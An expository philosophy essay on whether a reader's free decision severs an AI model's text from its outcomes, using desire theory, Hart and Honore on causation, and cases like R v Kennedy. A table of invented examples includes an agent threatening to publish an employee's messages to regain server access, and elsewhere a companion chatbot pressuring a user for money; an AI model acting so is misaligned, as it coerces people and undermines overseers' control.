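# Intervening human choices between AI-generated text and its consequences in the world

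## The argument that a reader's decision separates a model from the outcome

Large language models are programs that generate text in response to text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with a conversational interface. People ask them for things such as medical advice, legal letters and shopping tips, and sometimes act on the answers. Philosophers have begun to ask whether such a system can want anything or only produces the sentences that a creature with wants would produce, a question that matters in practice. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (circulated from 2024, published in a journal in 2026), Goldstein and Levinstein observe that one important account of harm is based on the satisfaction of desires, and that much of the worry about AI safety assumes that AI systems will have goals.

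The most popular theory of desire connects wanting something with bringing it about. A chatbot's text brings about very little unless someone reads it and acts on it. That person's decision is an *intervening choice*, and a result that a text produces only because a person decides to act on it is a *mediated outcome*. If the choice belongs to the reader, perhaps its results do too, and then it is hard to see how they could show anything about what the model wanted. To turn this suspicion into an argument, we need to know what the theory requires.

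### Wanting as a disposition to act

Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), philosophers hold theories built on this thought, called *action-based theories of desire*, more widely than any others. The version that recurs in writing about AI comes from Robert Stalnaker's 1984 book *Inquiry*, which says that someone with a desire for P has a disposition to act in "ways that would tend to bring it about that P" if all her beliefs were correct.

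A person can be disposed to satisfy a want without trying to, just as a glass is fragile while it sits safely in the cupboard. Pineda-Oliva (2021), in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, points out that dispositions need triggering circumstances and hold only when conditions are normal. That is why a sleeping person can still want a pay rise, and why a want can persist when a stronger one wins out. Someone can also want the temperature to drop even though she can't change the weather, because she would try if she came to believe that she could. A single piece of text therefore shows little about whether a language model wants something, since that depends on what the model would write or do across a range of circumstances.

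The word "tend" does not require success. Most charity appeals go unanswered, but the people who write them still want the money. The word "ways" is plural because someone who wants something usually acts by whichever means is available. In the encyclopedia's example, Janet wants a yellow mango, so she is disposed to go to the fridge, go to the shop, or ask her friend.

The clause about beliefs allows for error. A thirsty man who walks to a dry well still wants water, because his walk would get him some if the well were as full as he thinks. Stalnaker likewise defined belief in terms of desire, as a disposition to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. We therefore have to ascribe beliefs and desires together, and the desires we ascribe to a model will depend partly on what we think it believes about its readers. Pineda-Oliva loosens the belief clause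 slightly by letting perceptions and memories take the place of beliefs, and by requiring accuracy only of the states about how to get the desired thing.

Action-based theories of desire are disputed. A crude version that doesn't mention beliefs implies that a woman who stutters wants to stutter, because she is disposed to act in ways that bring stuttering about. A version that counts only actions the agent believes likely to produce the result avoids that problem, but it still implies that Dennis Stampe's tennis player wants to double-fault, because he believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault and, out of nerves, serves that way. Rival theories hold that desire consists in dispositions to feel pleasure, or in things appearing good. On a pure pleasure-based theory, a being could want things without any disposition to act, and the question of who brings about what would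 hardly arise. The argument from the reader's decision is therefore for people who accept some action-based theory. Many people do, and a language model is a serious candidate for having desires on that kind of theory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, use the name "narrow dispositionalism" for theories that don't mention conscious experience, including Stalnaker's, and conclude that some existing AI systems have desires on such theories.

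### Whether producing text is acting

A quicker way to deny that chatbots want anything is to deny that they act. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this objection in discussing affordances, the actions open to a system. A pure language model has no body and only produces text, which seems a poor basis for complex action.

They reply first that the objection is fragile, because some language models do control machinery. Google's PaLM-E, for example, joined a model to a robotic limb that could pick up a bag of potato chips from a counter when a user asked in writing. Their second reply, which matters more here, is that text already offers a rich enough space of alternatives. Much human action now takes place in text, and nothing seems to prevent a person who acted only through text from having beliefs and desires. As evidence they cite experiments by Mei and colleagues (2024), who had versions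 of ChatGPT play economic games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. The older version offered more as proposer if it had already played the responder, while the newer version asked for less as responder if it had already played the proposer.

Goldstein and Levinstein use the Ultimatum Game as one of the cases to show that text can be action, but an offer in that game pays only if the other player accepts it. Much of the life they imagine for a person who acts only through text also depends on other people's choices. She can order a bank transfer, but if she wants company she must write to people who may decline. A defender of the argument from the reader's decision can accept this and reply that making the offer is the proposer's action, but the payout is not.

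Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, separates the model from the outcome at a much earlier point than the reader's decision. He borrows J. L. Austin's division of speech into three kinds of act: saying something, doing something *in* saying it (advising, warning, appealing), and doing something *by* saying it (convincing, alarming, moving someone to give). The last kind requires a response from the hearer that the speaker does not control. Frankish denies that language models perform such acts, and also denies that they advise or warn. On his account, a model has a single basic desire, to play a "chat game" in which the moves are replies that would be cooperative by human standards. His reason for the denials is that models have no needs that communication could serve, not that hearers are free to decide how they respond. He takes it for granted that human speakers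 want to affect hearers who may not respond as they wish, so refuting the argument from the reader's decision would not refute his position.

One weakness of Frankish's position is its age. He tested his account on ChatGPT 3.5, and he held that human talk supports a richer set of desires because it is bound up with so much non-linguistic behaviour. The 2026 version of Goldstein and Levinstein's paper adds a passage, absent from their 2024 preprint, on agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with code editors, web browsers and file systems. It is natural to describe what these agents do in terms of beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein still leave open whether language models have the stable dispositions that desire requires, because users set the agents' goals, each session starts afresh, and training may leave only a patchwork of tendencies that shift with the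 prompt. The argument from the reader's decision needs only their more modest point that producing text can be a way of acting.

### The charity appeal

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a fundraising appeal for a charity that prevents blindness. The model writes the appeal (the *text*). A stranger reads it (the *reading*), thinks it over, and decides to give twenty pounds (the *intervening choice*). Her bank sends the money (the *payment*), and it reaches the charity's account (the *arrival*, which is the mediated outcome). Computers and banks handle most of these links without anyone thinking about them. The third link, her choice, is different because she could have closed the page instead.

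Researchers have built nearly this chain in the laboratory. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), participants read six posts that seemed to come from different charities, some written by a language model and some by people, and could give part of a ten-cent bonus to those charities. The sum was a little larger in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), where AI drew larger real donations from a £1 bonus than professional canvassers did.

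Another case, from outside the laboratory, is the AI Village, a project that gives AI agents their own computers and a goal, and streams what they do. AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap* describes how in 2025 four agents, running for about two hours a day over 30 days, chose the charity Helen Keller International, set up a page on the donation site JustGiving, and raised about $2,000. When the project repeated the exercise in 2026 with generally more capable models, the agents raised $510. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the fall mainly to the humans. Spectators had been the main source of donations the first time, and fewer of them were excited to follow along the second time.

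### The argument in steps

With *p* standing for some state of the world, such as the charity's having the money, the argument runs as follows.

1. To want p, a system must have a disposition to bring p about.
2. If a person makes a free and informed decision and p follows from it, then whoever prompted the decision did not bring p about.
3. Almost everything that a chatbot's text changes in the world beyond its readers' minds, it changes by way of such decisions.
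4. So, from 2 and 3, a chatbot that produces text hardly ever brings those changes about.
5. So, from 1 and 4, the text does not manifest a want for those changes.

Premise 1 comes from the action-based theory, and premise 3 is an empirical claim about how people use chatbots. Premise 2 is the contentious one. Its best-known source is in the philosophy of law, where H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a free, deliberate and informed act ends the causal chain that led up to it. Anyone who thinks that making an outcome more likely is enough for "bringing about" that outcome will reject premise 2.

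Stalnaker's clause about beliefs does not get the model around premise 2 if the model correctly believes that a person will read the appeal and make up her own mind. The world where all its beliefs are true then includes her decision, and even if it is certain that she will give, she is still the one who gives. The clause does matter for a model that is wrong about its situation. If the model believes its output goes straight to a payment program, then the world as it believes it to be has no reader, and its text counts as an attempt to move the money, even if a person in fact reads the output and thinks it over for a week. Strictly, then, the argument covers only systems that have a roughly correct picture of who decides what.

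The words "free and informed" restrict premise 2 further. A reader who gives because the appeal invented a famine has not made an informed decision, so the premise does not cover her. It also does not cover effects that nobody decides on. People do not ordinarily choose to be alarmed by a warning or comforted by kind words. The argument therefore leaves open that a model could want its reader to feel pity for the blind, but it implies that writing the appeal could not manifest a want that the blind get any money. This is an odd place to draw the boundary, though that does not refute the argument.

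### A claim about what wanting is and a claim about evidence

People who find the argument attractive may mean either of two things. The first is the *constitutive claim*, that a disposition to bring things about cannot consist in mediated outcomes. If it is true, a model could write brilliant appeals for years, each fitted to its reader and each followed by a donation, and none of this would be any part of its wanting the charity to have money. No experiment on appeals could show otherwise. The numbered argument is meant to establish this claim, and whether it succeeds depends on premise 2.

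The *evidential claim*, that mediated outcomes are poor evidence of what the model wants, is weaker and needs no theory of causation. How much money arrives depends on the readers' incomes, sympathies and attention, none of which is a fact about the model. Takings in the AI Village fell by about three quarters, but this doesn't establish that the 2026 agents cared less about the charity than their predecessors had, and Tekofsky warns against drawing straightforward conclusions from what was a field experiment. Mediated outcomes are still some evidence, and they become better evidence with many readers and a comparison between appeals, because the differences between individual readers begin to average out. The claim also concerns only outcomes, and the text itself, including how it changes when the circumstances change, may be much better evidence than the money.

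Even the constitutive claim does not establish that the model lacks the desire. Pineda-Oliva's person who wants cooler weather has a real desire but currently no way to act on it. A chatbot that can only converse might likewise be disposed to give the charity money but have no account to pay from. The argument rules out treating the chatbot's appeal as a manifestation of that disposition, but it leaves open what the model would do with a payment tool.

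### Output that software executes

Models increasingly have tools, and the argument does not cover what they do with them. When a coding agent issues a command to delete a file, a program carries it out and no reader decides whether it should, so Premise 2 does not apply. The same is true of the robotic limb that fetches the chips, and of the language agents that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss, which are characters in a simulated town called Smallville. A language model writes a text plan for each character's day, and the surrounding program makes the character follow it, whether or not anyone finds it persuasive.

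A single task can involve both output that software carries out and output that people choose whether to act on. One Smallville character aimed to hold a Valentine's Day party, and software turned its plan into a round of visits and invitations. The AI Village agents likewise created their donation page by operating a website, but the donations came from people who decided to give. A defender of the argument must say that the page's existence could manifest what the agents wanted, but that the money donated through it could not.

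He must also accept that a small change of settings can determine whether an outcome is the agent's doing. Some coding agents ask the user to approve each command before it runs. With approval switched off, the agent brings about the file's deletion. If approval is switched on and the user reads and understands the command, a free and informed decision comes before the deletion. By premise 2, the deletion is then no longer the agent's doing, although the model has produced exactly the same line of text.

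## Hart and Honoré on voluntary acts that end a causal chain

Premise 2 has this odd result because it treats all free and informed decisions alike. Hart and Honoré, legal philosophers at Oxford, distinguished between such decisions in *Causation in the Law* (1959; second edition 1985). English judges often said that they settled causal questions by common sense but seldom explained what that meant, and Hart and Honoré tried to spell it out. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, explains that they first studied how people use causal words outside the courts and then checked whether the same principles fitted the decided cases. Their theory covers both decisions that end an earlier actor's causal role and decisions that leave it intact.

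### Causes and mere conditions

An event usually depends on many things. When an arsonist burns down a house, the fire needs both his match and the oxygen in the air. Lawyers call each of these a *but-for* condition, because but for it the fire would not have happened. Most people would still name only the arsonist's act as the cause and treat the oxygen as a *mere condition*. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 12 Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law*, a set of teaching notes on the book, adds the case of a waiter who lays a table with a knife that someone then uses in a stabbing. The stabbing would not have happened without the waiter, but nobody would say that he caused it.

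The money in the charity example likewise depended on the donor's internet connection, her bank's computers, the model's text and her own decision. If she would not have given without reading the appeal, then the appeal was a but-for condition of her gift. Everyone in this debate can accept that, but they disagree about whether the appeal is more like the match or the waiter's knife. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, calls this a problem of causal selection, in which we already know which factors are relevant and want to know which of them should count as causes.

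### Explaining an event and attributing it to someone

In an *explanatory inquiry*, we ask for the cause of an event because we don't know how it came about. After a plane crash, for example, investigators may discover that lightning struck the aircraft, or trace a mechanical fault to a careless member of the ground crew. At other times we know what happened and want to know whose doing it was. This is an *attributive inquiry*, the kind courts mostly conduct. In *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts*, Dray (1986) continues the example by supposing everyone knows that a mechanic left the fault uncorrected and that the pilot did not use a procedure that would have dealt with it. Investigators must then decide whether to attribute the crash to the mechanic or the pilot.

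The argument from the reader's decision is also attributive. We could know every causal step between the appeal and the charity's bank account and still disagree about whether the model brought in the money. An explanatory question about the same events is easier to answer. If the charity asks why it received more in June than in May, "we sent out a better appeal" may be the right answer, even though every donor gave freely.

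Dray gives a reason to doubt that, on Hart and Honoré's theory, the appeal can explain the gifts if the donors alone bring them about. Hart and Honoré use the same criteria to pick out causes whether we are assigning responsibility or looking for an explanation. Dray argues that if the pilot's failure is causal enough to stop us from looking further back when we assign responsibility, it should also stop us when we want an explanation. By that reasoning, if the donors' decisions end the causal chain from the appeal when we assign responsibility for the gifts, they also end it when we explain the gifts, and the charity's answer about June is mistaken. That answer clearly isn't mistaken, so either Dray is wrong about the theory or the donors' decisions do not end the chain.

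### Abnormal conditions and voluntary acts

Hart and Honoré see a cause as essentially something that interferes with how things would otherwise have gone. They identify two kinds of cause, abnormal conditions and voluntary human acts.

What counts as abnormal depends on the setting. Oxygen is a mere condition of a house fire, but if it gets into a laboratory that the staff keep free of oxygen, and a fire follows, it is a cause. Abnormality also depends on who is asking. In the book's example of a famine in India, a peasant identifies the drought as the cause because he takes his government's food policy for granted, while the World Food Authority identifies the government's failure to build up reserves because it compares India with countries that have them. A fundraising appeal is therefore a poor candidate for a cause if the recipient gets three a day, but a better one if they have never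 received any.

A voluntary act can be a cause even when it is normal and predictable. In one of Dray's illustrations, a man knows that a hurricane is coming and weakens the bracing of his neighbour's roof. If the roof collapses, he caused the collapse, and the hurricane is part of the background. We also use voluntary acts to decide where to stop when we trace causes backwards. Thomson (1987), in *Causality and Rights*, quotes Hart and Honoré's remark that people often treat an act intended to produce the outcome as "a limit and also as still the cause". An investigator traces the collapse through the weakened bracing to the man who weakened it, but usually not to the quarrel that made him angry.

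### The fire in the bracken

In Hart and Honoré's best-known illustration, A throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. Just as the flames are about to go out, B, who has no arrangement with A, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the fire spreads and destroys the forest. Hart and Honoré hold that B caused the forest fire and A did not, even if A had hoped to burn the forest down.

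If a breeze had revived the dying flames instead of the petrol, we would trace the fire through the breeze to A's cigarette, even though the breeze would be just as necessary to the disaster and might make the same physical difference. An extraordinary coincidence can also end a chain. If A knocks B to the ground and a tree then happens to fall on B and kill him, A caused the bruises but not the death. The breeze doesn't end the chain because it is neither a coincidence nor anyone's decision.

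Under Hart and Honoré's rule, which underlies the bracken case, the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility. The second person must intend "to exploit the situation created by the first" and must not be "acting in concert with him". *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in criminal law, quotes the rule in full. B meets every condition because nobody forced him, he acted deliberately, he knew what petrol does to a fire, he used A's flames for his own purpose, and he was not working with A.

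This version of the rule is about responsibility, whereas premise 2 is about causation, and Hart and Honoré keep the two apart. Dray cites their example of a New Yorker who negligently starts a fire in his house, which spreads to the neighbour's house and then down the row. The law there made him liable only for the neighbour's house. Hart and Honoré insist that the law can limit his liability in this way but can't limit what he caused. Elsewhere, however, they state a causal version of the rule. Summers quotes them as holding that a free, deliberate and informed act of the exploiting kind "negatives causal connection", meaning that the earlier act no longer counts as a cause of what follows.

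On Hart and Honoré's view, a voluntary decision can end a causal chain, but a breeze does not. *Novus Actus and Beyond* traces this idea to philosophers who thought that a person's act is controlled either by their own will or by someone else's, so that the results of a voluntary act belong only to the person who did it. Joel Feinberg, however, thought that one person's voluntary act could belong partly to another. In a passage that Steward discusses in *Causing Things and Doing Things* (2014), Hart and Honoré compare causing harm from a distance with simply doing it, as when someone pushes or breaks a thing. They say the comparison fails once the harm also needs another person's act.

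The requirement that B exploit the situation matters for chatbots. A burglar who asks a chatbot how a certain lock works, and then opens one, is rather like the man with the petrol, because he has a purpose of his own and uses what he finds. Unlike him, the woman who gives twenty pounds after reading an appeal had no plan of her own that it served, and she does what the appeal was meant to get people to do. If "exploit" covered her, it would cover everyone who responds to anything, and Hart and Honoré would have had no reason to include the word.

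### When a reader's act is less than voluntary

Hart and Honoré use "voluntary" more strictly than most people do. An intentional act may still not count as voluntary if something was wrong with the choice. The table pairs the main defects with invented but plausible readers of a chatbot's text.

| What is wrong with the choice | A reader whose act has this defect |
|---|---|
| Threat | An employee restores an agent's access to a server because it has threatened to publish his private messages. |
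| Mistake | A patient takes twice the right dose because a chatbot misstated the strength of the tablets. |
| Duty | A hospital porter moves a patient because his job requires him to follow a scheduling assistant. |
| Self-preservation | A woman breaks down a neighbour's gate because a chatbot has warned her that fire is blocking the road. |
| Incapacity | A small child, or a user in the middle of a psychotic episode, does what a chatbot suggests. |
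| No time to reflect | A driver swerves the moment a voice assistant tells him to turn. |

The rule does not apply to any of these people, so their acts do not end the chain. The text is not necessarily the cause, though, because the cause may lie further back or elsewhere. MIT OpenCourseWare lists duress and predicaments created by the earlier agent among the factors that make an act less than voluntary, and the case of the woman at the gate shows why it matters who created the predicament. If the chatbot invented the fire, it caused her to break the gate. If the fire is real, the fire is the obvious cause of her flight, and the chatbot only told her about it. In the porter's case, we can trace the chain back past the software to the managers, who decided without being forced that staff should obey it.

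Deciding which acts belong in the table requires moral judgment as well as observation. Dray points out that we readily excuse someone who acts at gunpoint but not someone who acts to avoid a frown, and that the difference is partly moral because it depends on how important the threatened interest is. Deciding whether someone had a duty to act also requires moral judgment. A man who has promised the owner of a borrowed car that he will brake only at major intersections has no duty to run over a pedestrian between them. Suppose a lonely user gives money because a companion chatbot has said it will be hurt if he refuses. Whether he gave freely depends on how seriously he was entitled to take that claim. If premise 2 is true, this also affects whether the chatbot brought about the payment and whether its message could manifest a want for the money. It would be surprising if we had to decide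 what a person may reasonably fear before we could say what software wants.

Most people who act on a chatbot's reply are in none of these situations. They asked a question, have some idea of how reliable the answer is, and could do something else.

### Inducing and providing an opportunity

Even a fully voluntary act does not always end a causal chain. Summers notes that Hart and Honoré place their rule under what they call the central notion of causation and treat "interpersonal transactions" and "opportunities" separately.

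Interpersonal transactions are cases in which one person gives another a reason to act. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the examples of bribing, advising and persuading, where we naturally speak of *inducing* the other person's act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes a man who pays someone to kill his enemy. The killer may be calm, well informed and free to refuse, and the law treats him as the principal, but the paymaster is still responsible as his accomplice. Unlike the man with the petrol, who had his own reasons, the killer acts for the reason the paymaster gave him.

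It is less clear whether inducing requires a purpose. People who bribe or persuade normally aim to get someone to act. If inducing required that aim, we would have to know what a model wants before we could say that it had induced anyone, and the inquiry would be circular. But giving someone a reason does not require a purpose. A doctor who sets out the options neutrally can give her patient a decisive reason for surgery without caring which option he picks. Here, inducing means giving another person a reason that they then act on, whatever the giver's purposes.

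Providing an opportunity for harm is different from inducing someone to do it. If someone leaves a car unlocked overnight in New York and a thief takes it, the thief acts freely and exploits the situation, so by the rule alone the owner's carelessness would not be a cause of the loss. Hart and Honoré make an exception for "an opportunity, known to be commonly exploited, for doing harm". In a quiet village where nobody steals cars, they would hold that the theft was the thief's doing alone. Whether providing an opportunity counts as a cause therefore depends on what people generally do. Inducement has no such requirement, since a bribe that nobody has taken before still induces the first person who takes it.

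### Five kinds of text

Chatbots produce text of many kinds, and on this theory it matters a good deal which kind a reader acted on.

Advice is the simplest case. A user asks a chatbot whether to repair or replace his boiler. The chatbot recommends replacing it because parts for that boiler are hard to find, and he buys a new one for that reason. His purchase is voluntary, and the chatbot's advice induced it.

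An order gives people a reason to act only if whoever issues it has some authority over them. A chatbot usually has none, so if it writes "transfer the money today" and the reader does, he has probably taken the order as advice. The reader acts out of duty if an employer has given the software authority, as with the porter, and under duress if the order comes with a threat. In both cases his act is not fully voluntary, so we can trace the outcome back through him without the idea of inducing.

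Encouragement is harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds to its example a man who sells the killer his gun and another who reminds him how much he hates his victim. Hart and Honoré hesitate to call such help and encouragement straightforwardly causal, because the killer may have had access to another gun and may already have been full of hatred, in which case neither man made any difference. Other writers think this hesitation is misplaced. When a user announces that she has decided to leave her job and a chatbot replies that this is a brave choice, the reply may add nothing to her motivation. If she was wavering and the praise settled the matter, it is much closer to persuasion.

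A falsehood like the invented famine leaves the reader's act uninformed, so her act does not end the causal chain. But the falsehood has to bear on her decision. An appeal that gives the wrong founding year for the charity probably doesn't deprive anyone of an informed choice. A donor who wrongly believes that a person wrote the appeal still has the facts about blindness and about where her money goes, and many donors would not care who chose the words. But if she gave only because she thought a nurse at the clinic was writing to her, she was mistaken about something that mattered to her.

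Finally, a chatbot may give information that the user asked for. Someone who wants a bus timetable, or the account details of a charity she has already chosen, supplies the purpose herself. The chatbot gives her the means, and the closest causal relation is providing an opportunity. If a user does harm with the information, the test is whether people are known to use such information in that way. A list of household chemicals that must never be mixed has many innocent uses, and if one reader misuses it, Hart and Honoré would probably attribute the harm to him alone. But a chatbot that hands out other people's passwords has provided an opportunity that people commonly exploit. According to the encyclopedia, the law also has milder verbs for such contributions, including "enabling" and "facilitating".

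These kinds overlap, and one reply often contains several. "The pharmacy closes at six" is information, but to someone who needs a prescription and reads it at half past five, it is also a reason to leave the house. Someone who asks for "the facts" about two charities and gets a list that makes one look much better has in effect received advice. We have to look at what the reader did with the text as well as how it was worded.

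### The persuaded donor

The donor in the charity example gave freely, and she did so for a reason the appeal had given her, that twenty pounds could help to save someone's sight. Hart and Honoré would say she was induced. Their rule covers people who use a situation for their own ends, and they have a separate account of people who act on reasons that someone else has given them. Their theory therefore does not support premise 2 for readers whom a model persuades, who matter most to the argument. It better supports the premise when users request information for their own purposes, although even there it makes an exception for opportunities that people commonly exploit.

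The model put into the appeal the consideration that moved the donor, that a small sum could save someone's sight. Someone might still object that the model was only a ghostwriter, since the fundraiser asked for the appeal and published it in the charity's name, and the donor thinks of herself as responding to the charity. This is a fair point about who was asking her for money, but it doesn't change where the consideration came from. If the fundraiser had supplied it and the model had only tidied the grammar, it would be odd to say that the model induced anything. The objection does not arise when a chatbot talks to a potential donor directly, as in the experiment that compared AI with professional canvassers, because there is no fundraiser in between.

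A better reply for the defender of premise 2 is that inducing a gift differs from causing money to arrive. Hart and Honoré do distinguish inducing from the central notion of a cause. We would say that the appeal persuaded her to give, but might hesitate to say that it caused the charity's balance to rise. The defender could then insist that "bringing about", in the action-based theory of desire, means causing in the central sense. *Causation in the Law* neither requires nor forbids this reading, since it is not about desire. But the defender would be adding a premise, and it implies that a man who pays for a killing does not bring about his enemy's death, so his payment could not manifest a want for it. Most of us would regard the payment as strong evidence that he wanted his enemy dead.

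### Whether an assistant acts in concert with its user

Before the appeal reaches any donor, the fundraiser has to publish it. Suppose that she asks an assistant for a draft, sends it back twice with corrections, and posts the third version. Her posting it is also a voluntary act that stands between the model's text and the money. On Hart and Honoré's rule it cannot end the chain if she and the assistant were acting in concert. (The donors are a different matter, since they have arranged nothing with anyone.)

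In some ways she and the assistant look like collaborators. They divide the work, the assistant adjusts its drafts to her purpose, and each responds to what the other has done. But people can contribute to the same result without acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two hunters who independently shoot a third man at the same moment, and argues that philosophers, unlike courts, can't deem the hunters to have acted in concert just because a theory of causation would work better if they had.

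In ordinary cases, collaborators differ from the two hunters in having some shared aim. That makes the idea hard to apply here, because whether a model has aims is in dispute. If we say that the assistant acted in concert with the fundraiser, we already credit it with something like her wish to raise money. Under the rule, the fundraiser's decision ends the chain only if she and the assistant were not acting in concert. The defender of the argument must therefore first show that the assistant does not share her aim, which is close to what he wanted the rule to help him prove. Frankish would say that the model has no such aim.

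The user who approves a coding agent's command is in a similar position. She asked for the work, the agent proposed a step, and she agreed to it. She did not just happen upon the proposal and use it for a purpose of her own. We might describe this as joint work or as acting on advice, and Hart and Honoré would not treat her approval as breaking the causal chain from the agent's proposal in either case. The odd result about the deleted file follows from premise 2, not from their theory.

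### Doubts about the theory outside the law

Even if Hart and Honoré's theory supported premise 2, it might not be a good guide to causation. Summers takes it as an attempt to explain how judges reason, which leaves open whether they should reason that way. Thomson reads it as an account of when we will *say* that one thing caused another. In her example, A throws a brick at B for no reason and misses. The brick hits C, who is walking to the bus stop, and bounces off him into B's eye. C's walk was normal and he meant no harm, so on Hart and Honoré's theory his walk is presumably a mere condition of the injury. Thomson thinks that his walk did cause the injury, and that whether one event causes another can hardly depend on anyone's moral failings. If she is right, the rule about voluntary acts could accurately describe how we talk about causes without being a guide to what a model's text causes.

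Lipton has more sympathy for the project. He agrees that courts rely on the ordinary idea of causation, but thinks Hart and Honoré describe it wrongly. Many causes are neither abnormal nor voluntary acts. Sunlight warms rocks, for instance, and a man may change jobs because the new one pays better. Some things that are not causes also meet their conditions. In one example, Smith drives too fast for a while, slows to a normal speed, and later collides with a lorry at an intersection. The earlier speeding was abnormal, and without it he would have reached the intersection at a different moment and avoided the accident. But it was not a cause, because it did not make a collision any more likely.

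Lipton's most relevant example for chatbots involves a defendant who negligently leaves a lift shaft open and unguarded. A lad who knows that the lift isn't there pretends to be the operator and invites the plaintiff to step in, and the plaintiff falls and is injured. Hart and Honoré hold that the defendant's negligence did not cause the injuries, because the lad's act was free, deliberate and informed, and he exploited the situation. Lipton thinks the negligence may well have caused them, even though we would blame the lad and perhaps not hold the defendant responsible. In his view, leaving the shaft open was a cause if it irresistibly tempted a lad who would otherwise have done no harm, but not if the lad was bent on harm and would have found some other way to do it.

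Lipton therefore replaces the rule with two conditions. A cause must significantly raise the likelihood of its effect, and it must mark a difference between the case where the effect occurs and some contrasting case where it doesn't. An appeal meets both conditions if, among otherwise similar people, those who read it give more often than those who don't, even if they all decide freely. It fails them for a regular donor who would have sent the same sum that week anyway. On this view the intervening choice matters only so far as it affects how much difference the text made, and has no special power to end a causal chain.

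On this view, what the earlier actor knew also matters. If someone leaves a small fire unattended and a freak hurricane spreads it, we would not normally say that he caused the destruction unless he had seen a reliable forecast. Lipton's explanation is that we judge likelihood against a background of normal events, and that we add an abnormal event to the background when the person who acted foresaw it. Suppose, then, that a model writes to a man who almost never gives to charity, and has good grounds to predict that a story about his home town will change his mind. We would have more reason to say that the model caused his gift than if it had written the same story without any information about him. Hart and Honoré agree that foresight matters in the case of the hurricane, but they give free human decisions a special status that hurricanes lack.

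Lipton bases his verdict about the lift shaft on his own sense of what we would say. Summers complains that Hart and Honoré's critics, including Lipton, have relied on their intuitions just as Hart and Honoré did. He turned instead to experiments in which psychologists ask ordinary people to pick out causes, and he concludes that abnormality and voluntary choice both affect people's judgments, although the two principles need refining. So ordinary people probably do give voluntary acts special weight, as Hart and Honoré did. But they may give a reader's decision more weight than the text that prompted it and still count the text as a cause, whereas premise 2 requires them to deny that it was a cause at all.

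## How courts treat intervening decisions, from drug supply to chatbot lawsuits

Courts have to decide whether an earlier actor is still responsible for a result after someone else's later decision, not just which of the two mattered more. English courts use the doctrine of *novus actus interveniens*, Latin for "new intervening act", under which a later act can end an earlier actor's causal responsibility. The best legal support for Premise 2 is a 2007 decision about heroin. In several other cases, though, judges have treated the earlier act as a cause of the harm despite intervening decisions that look at least as deliberate.

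### The drug user's own choice

Marco Bosque told Simon Kennedy that he wanted "a bit to make him sleep". The case note *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008) recounts that Kennedy told him to take care not to go to sleep permanently, prepared a syringe of heroin and gave it to him. Bosque injected himself and handed back the empty syringe. He soon stopped breathing and died.

A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter. In 2001 the Court of Appeal held in a similar case that the self-injection caused the death, and that injecting oneself was not an offence. The CCRC, which sends possible miscarriages of justice back to the appeal courts, therefore referred Kennedy's conviction in 2004. The Court of Appeal upheld it, but the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, overturned it. The Lords had to decide when someone who helps to supply a drug is guilty of manslaughter if the user freely takes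 it and dies. They answered that where the user was "a fully-informed and responsible adult, never" (Inner Temple Library, *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, 2007).

Lord Bingham reasoned that the law treats informed adults of sound mind as able to make their own decisions. Bosque knew what was in the syringe and could have left it alone, so Kennedy did not cause him to take it. The Court of Appeal had thought that the two men might have administered the heroin together, since Kennedy had prepared it, but the Lords held that Bosque alone administered it. This supports the argument from the reader's decision. An assistant that drafts a whole fundraising appeal, leaving the fundraiser only to press a button, has done about as much as Kennedy, whose preparations did not make the injection a joint act.

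Lord Bingham relied on Hart and Honoré's rule and on an article by Glanville Williams, a leading English criminal lawyer, who went further than they did. In a passage reproduced on the blog nzcriminallaw (2007), Williams grants that a persuader's efforts may make it "very much more likely" that someone will do something, but says they don't cause the person to do it in the sense in which putting a kettle on the stove causes the water to boil. Hart and Honoré treated persuasion separately, as inducing. On Williams's view, which is very close to premise 2, the persuader does not cause the act at all, and the law can hold him liable only through its rules on accomplices.

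The kettle passage, however, describes only how the law regards a voluntary act "within the doctrine of responsibility". *Novus Actus and Beyond* reports that Williams said his doctrine was not "a scientific theory about the universe", and he accepted that researchers can and do study the causes of human behaviour. Whether a model is disposed to write text that tends to produce donations is a question about the kind of influence that Williams acknowledged but left out of his doctrine.

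The facts of *Kennedy* also differ from those of a persuasion case, because Bosque wanted the heroin before Kennedy did anything. The chatbot user most like him is one who asks for information for his own purposes, and premise 2 was already most plausible for that kind of user.

### Decisions that left the chain intact

The legal scholar Antje du Bois-Pedain argues in *Novus Actus and Beyond* that the formula "free, deliberate and informed" does not predict what courts decide. Two older English cases show the difficulty. In *Roberts* (1971), a young woman jumped from a moving car to escape the driver's sexual advances. The court held him responsible for her injuries, but said that the chain of causation would have broken if her reaction had been so "daft" that no reasonable person could have foreseen it. In *Blaue* (1975), a man stabbed a woman who then refused a blood transfusion that would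 have saved her life, because she was a Jehovah's Witness. The court held that he had caused her death.

These outcomes are the reverse of what we would expect if deliberate choices broke causal chains. A panicked leap is more likely to break the chain the more foolish it is, while a calm refusal based on lifelong convictions does not break it. Du Bois-Pedain reads both rulings as depending on whether the attacker could have foreseen the reaction. *Blaue* is better known for the principle that a violent man must take his victim as he finds her, including her beliefs, but that principle does not depend on whether her choice was free either.

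She considers reconciling these cases with *Kennedy* on the ground that the driver and the man with the knife forced their victims to react somehow, whereas Kennedy put no pressure on Bosque. If that is the real distinction, most chatbot users are like Bosque, since they can close the page. But she finds it odd that the Lords chose a drug addict craving his next fix as their model of free choice, when philosophers often use the addict as their standard example of someone who is not free.

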